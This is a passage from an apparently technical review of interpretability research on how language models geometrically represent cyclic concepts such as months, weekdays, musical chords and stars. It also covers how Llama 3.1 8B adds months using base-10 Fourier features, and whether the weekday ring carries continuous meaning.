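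They then computed vectors with 1,000 coordinates from the altered table of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors were close to the deleted entries.

The information comes from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose M* contains only these four words. Its entries are 1 for December with "ski" and for August with "beach", and −1 for the opposite pairings. "Ski" and "beach" each have an entry of 1 with themselves and −1 with each other, and all entries among months are 0. The largest eigenvalue is 3.24, and its eigenvector puts December at 0.67 and August at −0.67. The inner product of the two months is therefore −0.45. It differs from their entry of 0 in M* because vectors with a single coordinate can't reproduce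 M* exactly.

Karkada and colleagues turn this into a model with a hidden variable, the time of year t. Word i has a preferred time t<sub>i</sub>, and its probability rises and falls with the season:

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − t<sub>i</sub>)],

where g peaks at 0 and averages to 0 over the year. If two words occur independently once we know the season, then averaging the product of their probabilities over the year gives

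P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(t<sub>i</sub> − t<sub>j</sub>)],

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u)g(u + Δ). Co-occurrence therefore depends only on the difference between the preferred times, so translation symmetry is now a consequence of the model and no longer an assumption.

The model also explains why the circle is robust. The leading eigenvalues, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. No entry of M* is larger than 2 in magnitude, so setting the 144 entries for pairs of months to 0 can't shift any eigenvalue by more than 24. If there are enough seasonal words, this shift is small compared with the gaps, and the leading eigenvectors hardly change.

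To check that the season matters, Karkada and colleagues reduced the table to the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words. The months still came out in order. When the words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months no longer came out in order. Adding more seasonal words improved the reconstruction faster than adding randomly chosen words.

This robustness makes the theory harder to test in a language model. Under the theory, a model trained on text without any sentence that names two months would still arrange the months in a circle, so finding the circle would not be evidence against an origin in word counts. A decisive experiment would have to remove the seasonal pattern from many words at once. The robustness does suggest that a language model doesn't need passages such as "from January to March" to put the months in order.

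### Distance along the loop

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, start from distances and not from counts. They assume that the cosine between the vectors for two nearby values of a concept depends only on the distance d between the values:

cosine = g(d²),

where g is a smooth function that decreases at 0. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, which for small d is about −2g′(0)d². A small step in the concept therefore gives a step in the vectors that is √(−2g′(0)) times as long. Adding up small steps shows that lengths along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept. If the months satisfy the assumption, the path along the loop from January to April is three times as long as the one from January to February, even though the loop bends.

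The assumption resembles translation symmetry, but Modell and colleagues make it about the vectors and don't derive it from text. They also suggest that a model might benefit from the ripples, because a linear probe can compute more functions of a value when the curve occupies more dimensions. In the account based on counts, the ripples appear whether or not the model uses them.

The two theories give different results for very short distances. Under an exact exponential kernel, the squared distance between two vectors is proportional to d rather than d². Each halving of the steps used to measure the curve would then multiply its measured length by about 1.4, so the curve would have no finite length. Keeping only the slowest waves makes the length finite. Neither paper makes this comparison, but it fits a result from Modell and colleagues, who usually had to project vectors onto a few components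 before lengths along the curve matched distances in the concept.

Modell and colleagues examined the weekdays and months in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, using the sparse autoencoder features that Engels and colleagues had found. In three dimensions, both loops bend clearly through the third component, which the earlier two-dimensional plots did not show. The second circle in the weekday example would look like this, though Modell and colleagues published their plots before the derivation.

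Modell and colleagues also tested path lengths on dates and years. In an OpenAI text embedding model, path lengths along the loop of calendar dates had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century were in nearly perfect order but not evenly spaced. When they replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation was 0.99. On that scale, the nine years from 1990 to 1999 cover almost five times as much of the curve as those from 1900 to 1909. They chose the logarithm after finding that even spacing didn't fit, so it needs to be tested on other models. If it holds up, translation symmetry can be only approximate for years, at least in GPT-2.

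### Circles that depend on a lack of space

A model with more features than dimensions can't keep them all perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), independent and equally important features spread out into regular polyhedra, which keeps them from interfering. This doesn't explain why December would be next to January. The paper also reported that correlated features sometimes merge, but it offered no general theory of correlated features.

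In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue that interference between correlated features can help. They trained a small network on lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The network compresses each list into m numbers and tries to reconstruct it. If the vectors for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, the presence of "December" raises the network's estimate that "Christmas" is present too, which is usually right. The network subtracts a threshold from each estimate and sets negative results to zero, which removes many false alarms.

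With m = 1,000, the vectors for the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. The same circle appeared when Prieto and colleagues computed principal components from the data's columns for the twelve months, without training anything.

They also trained the network on twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations and varied the number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, the network placed them in pairs pointing in opposite directions. With twelve, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and they no longer formed a circle. Weight decay, which penalises squared weights, favours arrangements that use correlations. Keeping 10,000 words at full strength takes a total squared weight of about 10,000, whereas projecting them onto 1,000 shared directions takes 1,000.

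This differs from the word2vec account, in which the circle remains however many dimensions there are. Word2vec fits the inner products to the counts, so the vectors for January and February have to overlap. The network of Prieto and colleagues has to reconstruct each word separately, so overlap is useful only when there are too few dimensions. A language model does neither of these tasks exactly. Gemma 2 2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so we would expect a circle there under both accounts. Training models of different widths on the same text could help to distinguish the two accounts.

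### Other symmetries, from Bach's chords to the stars

Shifting every month by the same interval is one way to rearrange words without changing their co-occurrence. Storan and colleagues extend the derivation to any group of rearrangements, meaning a set that contains the reverse of each rearrangement and the combination of any two. Their theorems apply when, for any two words in the family, some rearrangement in the group takes one to the other. The group then determines the functions that make up the word vectors. For shifts around a cycle, these functions are sines and cosines. The branch swaps in Nava and Wyart's trees also form a group, but none of them takes "organism" to "bird", so the theorems don't cover a tree that includes words at several levels.

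To test the theory on something other than months, Storan and colleagues used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. They averaged the chords' co-occurrence table over two kinds of rearrangement, one that moves every chord up by the same number of semitones and one that reflects the scale and exchanges major with minor. The averaging preserved 82% of the table's variation, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords preserved nearly as much. The theory then predicts that the major and minor chords lie on two circles of equal size in the same plane. The leading plane matched this prediction with an average cosine of 0.98, and neighbouring chords of the same kind on it were a fifth apart, as in the circle of fifths.

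The third test concerns Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters and is much larger than Gemma 2 2B or Mistral 7B. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that it represents 188 stars and constellations on a sphere when the prompt asks about their positions in the sky. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the predicted components are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. The simplest three give the sphere, and the next five are its ripples.

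At layer 72, Storan and colleagues found both the sphere and the ripples. The average cosine with the predicted positions was 0.92 for the sphere and 0.73 for the ripples, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 when they shuffled the objects. The components came in the predicted order in five of the seven models they examined. But the angle between two objects accounted for only about half the variation in their inner products.

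The evidence that word counts produce this sphere is weaker. In the Wikipedia extract that gave a good circle of months, how often stars occurred together had almost no relation to their positions. Storan and colleagues therefore searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which objects close together in the sky tended to occur together. Vectors from these books matched the true positions with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Because they selected the books for the pattern the theory requires, the result shows that some text could produce a sphere, but not that Mistral learned its sphere from such text. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would match the model's accuracy. Mistral could also have learned the positions from tables of coordinates, which counts of nearby star names would largely miss.

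## How Llama computes six months after August

Word counts can produce a circle of months in a model that does no arithmetic, so finding the circle doesn't show that a model calculates with it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses the circle to add months. They found the circle at the word "August", but the model treats August as 8 and adds 6 rather than moving halfway round the circle. It gets 14 with the mechanism it also uses for "8 + 6 =", then converts 14 to February.

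### Numbers on several circles at once

The argument relies on earlier work about how language models represent numbers. Models place each number along a line and also on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number n is at the point (cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T), so numbers that are T apart fall on the same point. A circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a circle with period 10 groups numbers by their last digit. Researchers call these coordinates Fourier features because each one rises and falls as a wave when n increases.

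*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 further trained on sums such as 15 + 93. The scores for possible answers contained strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and much slower waves. Removing the slow waves from the MLP outputs cut accuracy from 99.7% to 35.9%. The wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Removing the fast waves from the attention outputs cut accuracy to 78.4% and caused errors smaller than 6. The slow waves therefore give the answer's rough size, while the fast waves give its last digit.

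These waves come from training on ordinary text. A small GPT-2 trained only on sums reached 54% accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the pre-trained model's number vectors and kept them fixed during training, it reached 100%.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters. They approximated its activation for a number n by a weighted sum of n and its coordinates on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they substituted this approximation for the real activation in addition prompts, it had up to 86% of the real activation's effect, compared with 37% for a polynomial with the same number of terms. They concluded that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers by adding angles, as in the "clock" method seen in small networks. They could not isolate the step that combines the angles,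 and their evidence was weaker for Llama than for the other two models.

The table shows how this would work for August. It gives the angle of each number in degrees, calculated from the formula.

| Period of the circle | 8 (August) | 6 | 14 (the sum) | 2 (February) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 216 | 72 | 288 | 144 |
| 10 | 288 | 216 | 144 | 72 |
| 20 | 144 | 108 | 252 | 36 |
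| 50 | 58 | 43 | 101 | 14 |
| 100 | 29 | 22 | 50 | 7 |
| 12 (the months) | 240 | 180 | 60 | 60 |

On every circle, the angles for 8 and 6 add up to the angle for 14, after subtracting a full turn where necessary. On the circle of months, 14 and 2 are the same point, so a model that added there would reach February directly. On the circles with periods from 5 to 100, 14 and 2 are different points, so a model that adds there still has to convert 14 into February. The periods therefore show which calculation a model does. A period of 2 doesn't distinguish the two calculations for months, because 12 is even, but periods of 5 and 10 fit decimal numbers and don't fit a cycle of 7 or 12.

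A circle with period 100 would barely separate neighbouring numbers by itself. The cosine between the positions of 14 and 15 is 0.998 on that circle, 0.81 on the circle with period 10, and −1 on the circle with period 2. The same problem arose in the small network that added modulo 113.

### The layer where month and interval meet

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with intervals of up to two full cycles. They also gave it plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100. They first looked for where the model combines the starting point with the interval.

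For this they used distributed alignment search, which trains a small set of directions so that copying an activation's components along them from one prompt to another changes only one ingredient of the answer. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". They trained the directions separately for each task and tested them on 512 held-out pairs of prompts. The table gives the success rates at the last token of the prompt, immediately before and after the MLP in layer 18. For plain addition, the starting point and the interval are the two numbers in the sum.

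| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Interval, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The interval reaches the last token at about layer 15, and attention in layer 18 seems to bring in the starting month. After layer 18's MLP, copying the starting month succeeds about 80 percentage points less often than before it, while copying the answer now works, so this MLP appears to do much of the calculation. In plain addition, the two numbers are harder to replace separately, perhaps because the model has already begun to mix them.

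Feucht and colleagues then looked for the calendar circles using the method of Engels and colleagues, who fitted a circle within the first five principal components. They found a circle for the starting month or day at its own token throughout the layers. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer becomes available.

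This result alone doesn't rule out a circle in layer 18. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues saw the circle of answers only after subtracting the separate effects of the day and the duration. A search limited to five components could miss a circle that appears only after this subtraction. The stronger evidence comes from moving sums between different kinds of prompts.

### Exchanging sums between months and plain addition

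If Llama represents "six months after August" as 14, we should be able to replace this 14 with one from an ordinary sum. Feucht and colleagues copied the answer components from "6 + 8 =" into unrelated questions about months, expecting "February". They reused the directions they had found for the two tasks, without further training. At layer 18, Llama gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the success rate was about the same as Llama's accuracy on ordinary questions with the same sums. Llama answered with a month rather than "14", so the later layers had converted the number.

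They also copied in the other direction, from questions about months into unrelated sums. Llama then wrote the sum from the months question in more than 60% of cases, and never wrote a month. Two months questions with the answer "September" led to different numbers when their sums were 9 and 21. On a circle of months, these two sums are the same point, so the information the model uses at layer 18 can't be only a position on that circle.

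The 60% includes answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that calendar questions never require Llama to represent the hundreds digit. The error is also consistent with Llama using circles, because the periods from 2 to 100 in the first table all divide 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on each of those circles.

The experiment also showed that Llama sometimes computes the correct sum but still gives the wrong answer. For example, Llama fails on "twenty months after October", but copying its answer components into a plain sum can produce 30, which is 10 (for October) + 20. Among months questions Llama answered wrongly, 63% of such interventions gave the correct sum.

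### Steering with waves learned from plain addition

Feucht and colleagues next tested whether the shared sum is made up of the waves that earlier work had found. For each period from 1 to 150, they trained a pair of linear probes to recover the sine and cosine of the sum from Llama's activations on plain addition. The probes worked well for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. For longer periods, the signal was strong but spread over many neighbouring periods, so they chose 50 and 100 partly because they expected the model to use base 10.

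On the calendar questions at layer 18, these probes again found the sums on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. We would not expect probes trained on plain sums to find a period of 12, so the useful result is that they transfer to months.

They then used the probes to steer the model. "Four months after March" has a sum of 7, so the answer is July. Setting each circle to the position for 6 should change the answer to June. On average, this moved probability to the intended answer on all four tasks, but the effect varied by question. It worked for most targets in "seven months after January" but largely failed in "three months after January".

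Feucht and colleagues also had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. They take this as a sign that the waves at layer 18 may not fully override the rest of the model's computation. Steering this strong shows that the waves can influence the answer, but not how much they normally contribute.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, each of which multiplies a fixed vector by a number that depends on the input and adds the result to the activation. In layer 18, Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons whose vectors lie largely within the directions for the answer. They found 28 for plain addition, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. All the neurons they found for months and weekdays were among these 28, as were all but one of those for hours. The table gives Llama's accuracy when they switched off either these 28 neurons or all the others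 in the layer's MLP. The calendar rows cover intervals of up to one full cycle.

| Task | All neurons | Without the 28 | Only the 28 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution, but Llama's accuracy without them is still well above chance, so other parts of the model must contribute too. The neurons also mattered when Feucht and colleagues reworded the questions, although Llama's accuracy depended heavily on the wording. When asked when a pregnant woman would give birth, it named the right month only 19% of the time.

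The neurons fall into groups, one for each of the six periods. A neuron that responds with a period of 10 adds a vector in the plane of the circle with period 10. One such neuron responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June, so by this point the model treats June as 6. Within a group, the neurons' vectors add up to one that points to the sum's position on the circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the total vector in the plane with period 5 points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

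Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two functions of the activation. On the hours task, in 17 of the 28 neurons, one factor depends mainly on the starting time and the other mainly on the interval. In one neuron, the first factor responds to hours that are multiples of five, and the second to intervals of one, six, eleven and so on. The clock method needs such products. Kantamneni and Tegmark had suggested that this type of MLP might explain why their description fitted Llama less well.

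Two neurons have a period of 2, one for odd sums and one for even sums. Switching off only these two shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours, as expected if the slower waves determine the approximate sum and the faster ones make it exact.

### A circle the model reads but doesn't add on

These results are compatible with the experiments of Engels and colleagues, who changed the answer by moving a day or month around its circle in Llama 3 8B, the previous version of this model. They moved it at its own token, before the model combined it with the interval. This changes the input to the calculation, so it has the same effect whether the model adds on the circle or in base 10. For example, suppose we move August to October's position in "six months after August". A model that adds on the circle of months would turn October by half a circle and answer "April". A model that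 adds in base 10 would read the new position as 10, calculate 16, and also answer "April".

The timing is also compatible. Engels and colleagues' interventions stopped working after about layers 15 to 17, when the model copies the day or month to the last token. They found a clear circle of answers in Mistral at layer 25, and Feucht and colleagues could reliably find one in Llama only from layers 22 to 25. Engels and colleagues suggested that the late MLPs produce this circle by the clock method or a variant of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model adds the angles of decimal numbers, and the circle of months appears after the addition.

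A model can therefore contain a shape without using it in a particular calculation, so its use has to be checked at each step. Llama seems to use the plane of the months to identify August, and it represents February on a similar circle at the end, but it could still do the addition between them without using that circle. An experiment that changes the input can't show how the model adds, however large its effect. Feucht and colleagues could distinguish the two mechanisms because they examined an intermediate result, which would be 14 under one mechanism and 2 under the other.

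### From 14 back to February

Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse how the later layers turn 14 into February, the step where Llama makes most of its mistakes. The table gives Llama's accuracy by the size of the sum, where January and Monday count as 1 and a time counts as its hour.

| Sum | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the first cycle (up to 12, 7 or 24) | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
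| Within the second cycle | 68.1% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| Within the third cycle | 30.8% | 25.0% | 17.8% |

If Llama added on a circle, "four months after November" would be no harder than "four months after January", because both require the same rotation. If it added ordinary numbers, only the first sum would exceed 12 and have to be reduced. This extra step could also explain Mistral 7B's errors on "seven days" in the earlier tests, since Monday plus seven is 8, which has to be reduced to 1. But Mistral made few errors on "twelve months", which also takes the sum past 12, so its errors don't show which mechanism it uses.

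Like the previous version, Llama 3.1 8B is poor at explicit problems such as "(8 + 6) mod 12", even for sums in the same range. It may have learned separate associations for the calendar, such as one between 14 and February, and weaker ones for larger numbers, but this has not been tested.

It is also unclear how Llama numbers weekdays. When Feucht and colleagues copied sums from weekday questions into plain addition, the results were four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In the steering experiment, they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0, and they have no good explanation for this. The two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, which is the same point as 0 on the only circles they used to steer weekdays, those with periods 2, 5 and 10. The following Monday would be 12, which is the same point as 2 on these circles,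 two days after Saturday.

The mechanism may also differ between models. Feucht and colleagues tested only Llama 3.1 8B, and only on questions that add an interval, not on ones that subtract, such as "what month is four months before July?". Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in several other models, but those models may not use them for months. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, whereas Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that such a model needs another method to combine the digits, so even 8 + 6 must work somewhat differently in Gemma.

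## Whether the points between two weekdays mean anything

Even if Llama doesn't use its circle of weekdays to do addition, the circle could still represent time. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might then mean midnight, or uncertainty about which of the two days it is. Or the model may just have seven separate states arranged in a ring, with nothing meaningful between them. Word counts could produce such a ring, since they determine a position for each day name but not a meaning for the points in between.

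### Steering along a curve through seven averages

The main evidence for a continuous ring comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the last token's activation at layer 28, near the end of the network. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, so the average for Wednesday includes "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday". Then they fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

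They also fitted a curve to the model's answers. Each answer is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens. The distance between two answers p and q is

d(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√p<sub>i</sub> − √q<sub>i</sub>)²),

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. The average answers form a loop in calendar order too, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to the days next to the right one. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99. When Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distances between activations in a straight line instead, the correlation was 0.89.

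To steer the model, researchers replaced its activation with 50 successive points on the curve around the ring from one day's average to another's. Between Monday and Thursday, probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Along a straight line across the ring, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The answers' total deviation from the curve of normal answers was 0.34 for paths along the ring and 0.93 for straight lines. *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* (2026) reproduces the weekday curve in Gemma 2 2B. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also reports smooth changes when steering between averages such as the one for "Wednesday".

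These results are good evidence that the order of the days matters at layer 28, but much weaker evidence about the points between them. A model with seven separate states would also pass through Tuesday and Wednesday on the way to Thursday, because the curve is built to go through their averages. Between neighbouring days, the curve and the straight line are close together, so comparing them reveals little. The "normal" answers between two days are also interpolated, from a curve that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted through seven averages.

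A gradual change in the answer doesn't show that the points in between have a meaning, because softmax would produce the same smooth change on a path between unrelated words, such as "dog" and "sandwich". Suppose that the log odds of "Monday" against "Tuesday" fall steadily from 4 to −4 along the path, and that all other words have negligible probability. The probability of "Monday" is then 98% at the start, 88% a quarter of the way along, 50% halfway, 12% three quarters of the way along and 2% at the end.

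*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover concepts from activations, samples points on curves between averages and checks whether those points lead to valid outputs. For weekdays this is a weak test of continuity, because a point between Monday and Tuesday would pass if the model wrote about either day.

### Steps at layer 2

In October 2026, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested continuity more directly in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They reasoned that layer 28 is too close to the output to test this well, because small changes in an activation there turn almost directly into small changes in the scores. If a point between two days has a meaning, the model should also be able to use it early in the network, where many layers still have to process it.

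They fitted the same kind of curve at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, using the activation of the weekday token in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." To steer the model, they subtracted the average activation for the day in the sentence and added a point on the ring, which leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. They then moved around the ring in equal steps and measured how much the model's predictions and the activation of the final full stop at layer 28 changed.

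Both measures barely changed near each day but changed quickly in the gaps between days, so a plot of the total change looks like a staircase with seven steps. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother curve. The contrast between days and gaps grew from layer to layer, so the output layer can't be its only cause.

Gupta and colleagues avoided calendar questions because these prompt the model to name a day, which could produce steps by itself. The seven day names together have 74% of the probability after such a question, but only 2% at the end of the sentences Gupta and colleagues used. When they repeated the experiment on Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, they again found steps at the weekday token and smooth change at the answer position. The steps on those questions might come from the base-10 sum that Llama computes in between, which needs a whole number, but the sentence about the missed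 train involves no sum.

### Seven regions of low sensitivity

The steps resemble a more general effect described in *Activation plateaus*, where moving from one text's activation to another's can change very little for most of the way and then cause a sudden switch. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports stable regions of this kind in trained models but not in randomly initialised ones, with boundaries that sharpen during training. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that the plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement, which fits the difference between layers 2 and 28.

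Activations from real text tend to lie in such stable regions, so Gupta and colleagues used sensitivity to judge which parts of the ring resemble real activations. For each point, they computed the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each coordinate at layer 28 changes with each coordinate at layer 2. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures the combined sensitivity to small changes in all directions. They computed this norm at 56 angles around the ring and 17 distances from its centre, up to 1.6 times the ring's radius.

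The map for Llama has seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity extend beyond the ring like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how many times more sensitive the models are between days than at the days themselves.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
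| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction unrelated to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The contrast along the ring is large in Llama and Mistral, and it is the same effect as the staircase. But Llama's overall contrast is only 12%. GPT-2 XL has a modest contrast along the ring and almost none in the other directions, so the evidence for seven spokes comes mainly from Llama and Mistral.

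The day names strengthen the pattern but don't fully explain it. Even when "Tuesday" is a very unlikely next word, its score rises and falls sharply as the steering passes Tuesday's place on the ring. Gupta and colleagues therefore set the probabilities of all the day names to zero and again measured how much the predictions changed with each step. The changes were much smaller but still had seven peaks. The tokens whose scores followed the sevenfold rhythm most closely were not day names, and their unembedding vectors were no more similar to those of the day names than random tokens' vectors were.

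Low sensitivity is also an imperfect sign that an activation is normal. Gupta and colleagues write that they can't be sure it is reliable, and nobody fully understands what causes the plateaus. If the model did represent the time between Monday and Tuesday, those activations might also lie off the fitted curve, which would then pass through abnormal points even though the concept was continuous. It is therefore important to check whether any text produces activations in the gaps.

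### Clock times

Time of day is the most natural candidate for what the points between two weekdays represent. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift Mistral's representation of a day towards those of its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times and all seven days, and examined the activation of the weekday token.

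The first principal component separated the hours, and the weekday ring lay in the plane of the second and third. That plane contained only 0.2% of the variation among the clock times' averages. Llama therefore represents the hour at the weekday token, but almost at a right angle to the ring's plane.

To measure the remaining effect of time of day, they projected each activation onto the plane of the ring and measured its angle from that day's average. Early times shifted the days backwards and late times shifted them forwards, but never by more than 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring represented time evenly, midnight would be about 26 degrees from noon.

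Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the days by similar amounts. These figures are averages over the seven days, so a shift shared by all the days would mostly cancel out. Even a phrase about the weather therefore seems to turn the ring slightly, which makes the small turn for "late" hard to interpret as time.

Small shifts could still matter if later layers use them, so Gupta and colleagues tested this by steering. They used unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the model's average predicted hour across 625 ways of writing a time. They moved the activation of "Wednesday" up to halfway towards Thursday or Tuesday. For comparison, they made changes of the same size in two other directions. One was the difference between "late" and "early" activations after removing the part along the ring, and the other was random.

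| Direction of steering | Change in the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring | Less than 0.02 hours |
| "Late" minus "early", off the ring | −1.8 hours towards "early", +1.1 hours towards "late" |
| Random | Less than 0.03 hours |

The predicted time changed by 0.02 hours, or about one minute, but it should have moved by hours if the halfway point meant midnight. The second direction was expected to work because it comes from the words "late" and "early", but it shows that a step of this size is enough to move the prediction. This comparison is the strongest evidence against the ring representing continuous time, because it doesn't depend on any assumption about plateaus.

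### Two possible days

A point between two days could instead represent uncertainty between them. When steering at layer 28 moves probability gradually from Monday to Tuesday, the halfway point gives the two days similar probabilities. Gupta and colleagues therefore looked at where Llama represents uncertainty that comes from the text itself. Their main dataset has 6,720 sentences, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", at five levels from certainty about one day to certainty about the other.

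They described the position of the final full stop's activation at layer 28, in the plane of the ring, by an angle and a radius, with 0 at the centre and 1 on the ring. Uncertainty changed the radius. The angle did not change steadily from one day to the other, as it would have if uncertainty moved the activation around the ring. For days two apart, the average radius was 0.56 when the sentence expressed certainty and 0.43 when it favoured neither day. The activation stayed near the spoke of one of the two days and moved inwards, as if the model represented that day more weakly. When the wording favoured the other day, most activations were on that day's spoke, and they moved outwards as the stated confidence grew.

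This also shows how an average can mislead. If half the activations for an even split are near Monday and half are near Wednesday, their average lies between the two, where there may be no activations. Gupta and colleagues had to separate the two groups to see this.

The angles were not very precise. Points were typically about 0.2 days from the nearest spoke, for both certain and uncertain sentences. If the nearest spoke can be any of the seven, points spread evenly around the ring would be 0.25 days away on average, so the two groups visible in the plots are better evidence than this number. The groups are clear across several wordings when the days are two or three apart, but they overlap for neighbouring days, the case that matters most for the gaps in the ring.

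Wurgaft and colleagues found similar evidence when they asked Llama 3.1 70B to add as many as 20 days to a weekday. The model became less certain as the number grew. When they grouped the activations by the size of the number, each group formed its own circle, and the circles were stacked into a curved cylinder, so uncertainty again had its own dimension. Steering around each circle still moved probability through the days in order, but in the groups with larger numbers, more of the probability was spread over other days.

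### Weekdays in web text

The gaps between weekdays could mean something other than time or uncertainty. To search more broadly, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring at layer 28 and examined the weekday token in the other 32,799.

Activations for the same day were scattered around their average by 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so activations at first seemed to fill the gaps between days. But the scatter could arise in two ways. An excerpt might turn the ring, moving Monday towards Tuesday, or it might shift all seven days together, leaving their relative positions unchanged.

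To tell these apart, Gupta and colleagues replaced the last word of every excerpt with each of the other six days, then subtracted the average of the seven activations. This removes any shift that the days share, but not a rotation of the ring. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, about half the distance from a day to the midpoint between it and the next day, and the activations formed seven distinct clusters. The text before the weekday had therefore mostly shifted the whole ring and rotated it only a little.

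The test can't detect the effect of a time of day that comes after the weekday, as it often does in English. A token's activation in these models doesn't depend on later text, so the activation of "Monday" in "Monday night" can't reflect "night". The excerpts also end at the weekday, so they could show an effect of "at 9 p.m. on Monday" but not of "Monday at 9 p.m." The activation of a later token might combine the weekday and the time, although the ring at later tokens in these excerpts shrank to about a tenth of its size.

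If the ring has only seven values, it is a mixture under the strict definition of Engels and colleagues. The days would still lie in order around a ring in a plane, and moving one would still change the model's answer.

### What manifold steering can still claim

Wurgaft and colleagues could accept nearly all of this. Their main claim is that steering along the curve changes the answer in an orderly way, while cutting across it doesn't. Gupta and colleagues also found smooth change at layer 28, so they dispute only the interpretation of this result. Wurgaft and colleagues say they chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the concept.

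They could also reply that the two experiments concern different rings. The activation of the weekday token at layer 2 represents the day in the question or sentence, while the activation at the end of a calendar question at layer 28 represents the answer. Steps on the first ring don't prove that the second is discrete. However, Gupta and colleagues also tested uncertainty and web text at layer 28 and found little sign of meaningful points between days. They didn't run those tests at the position where the model answers a calendar question. Apart from the sensitivity measurements, their main results come only from Llama 3.1 8B.

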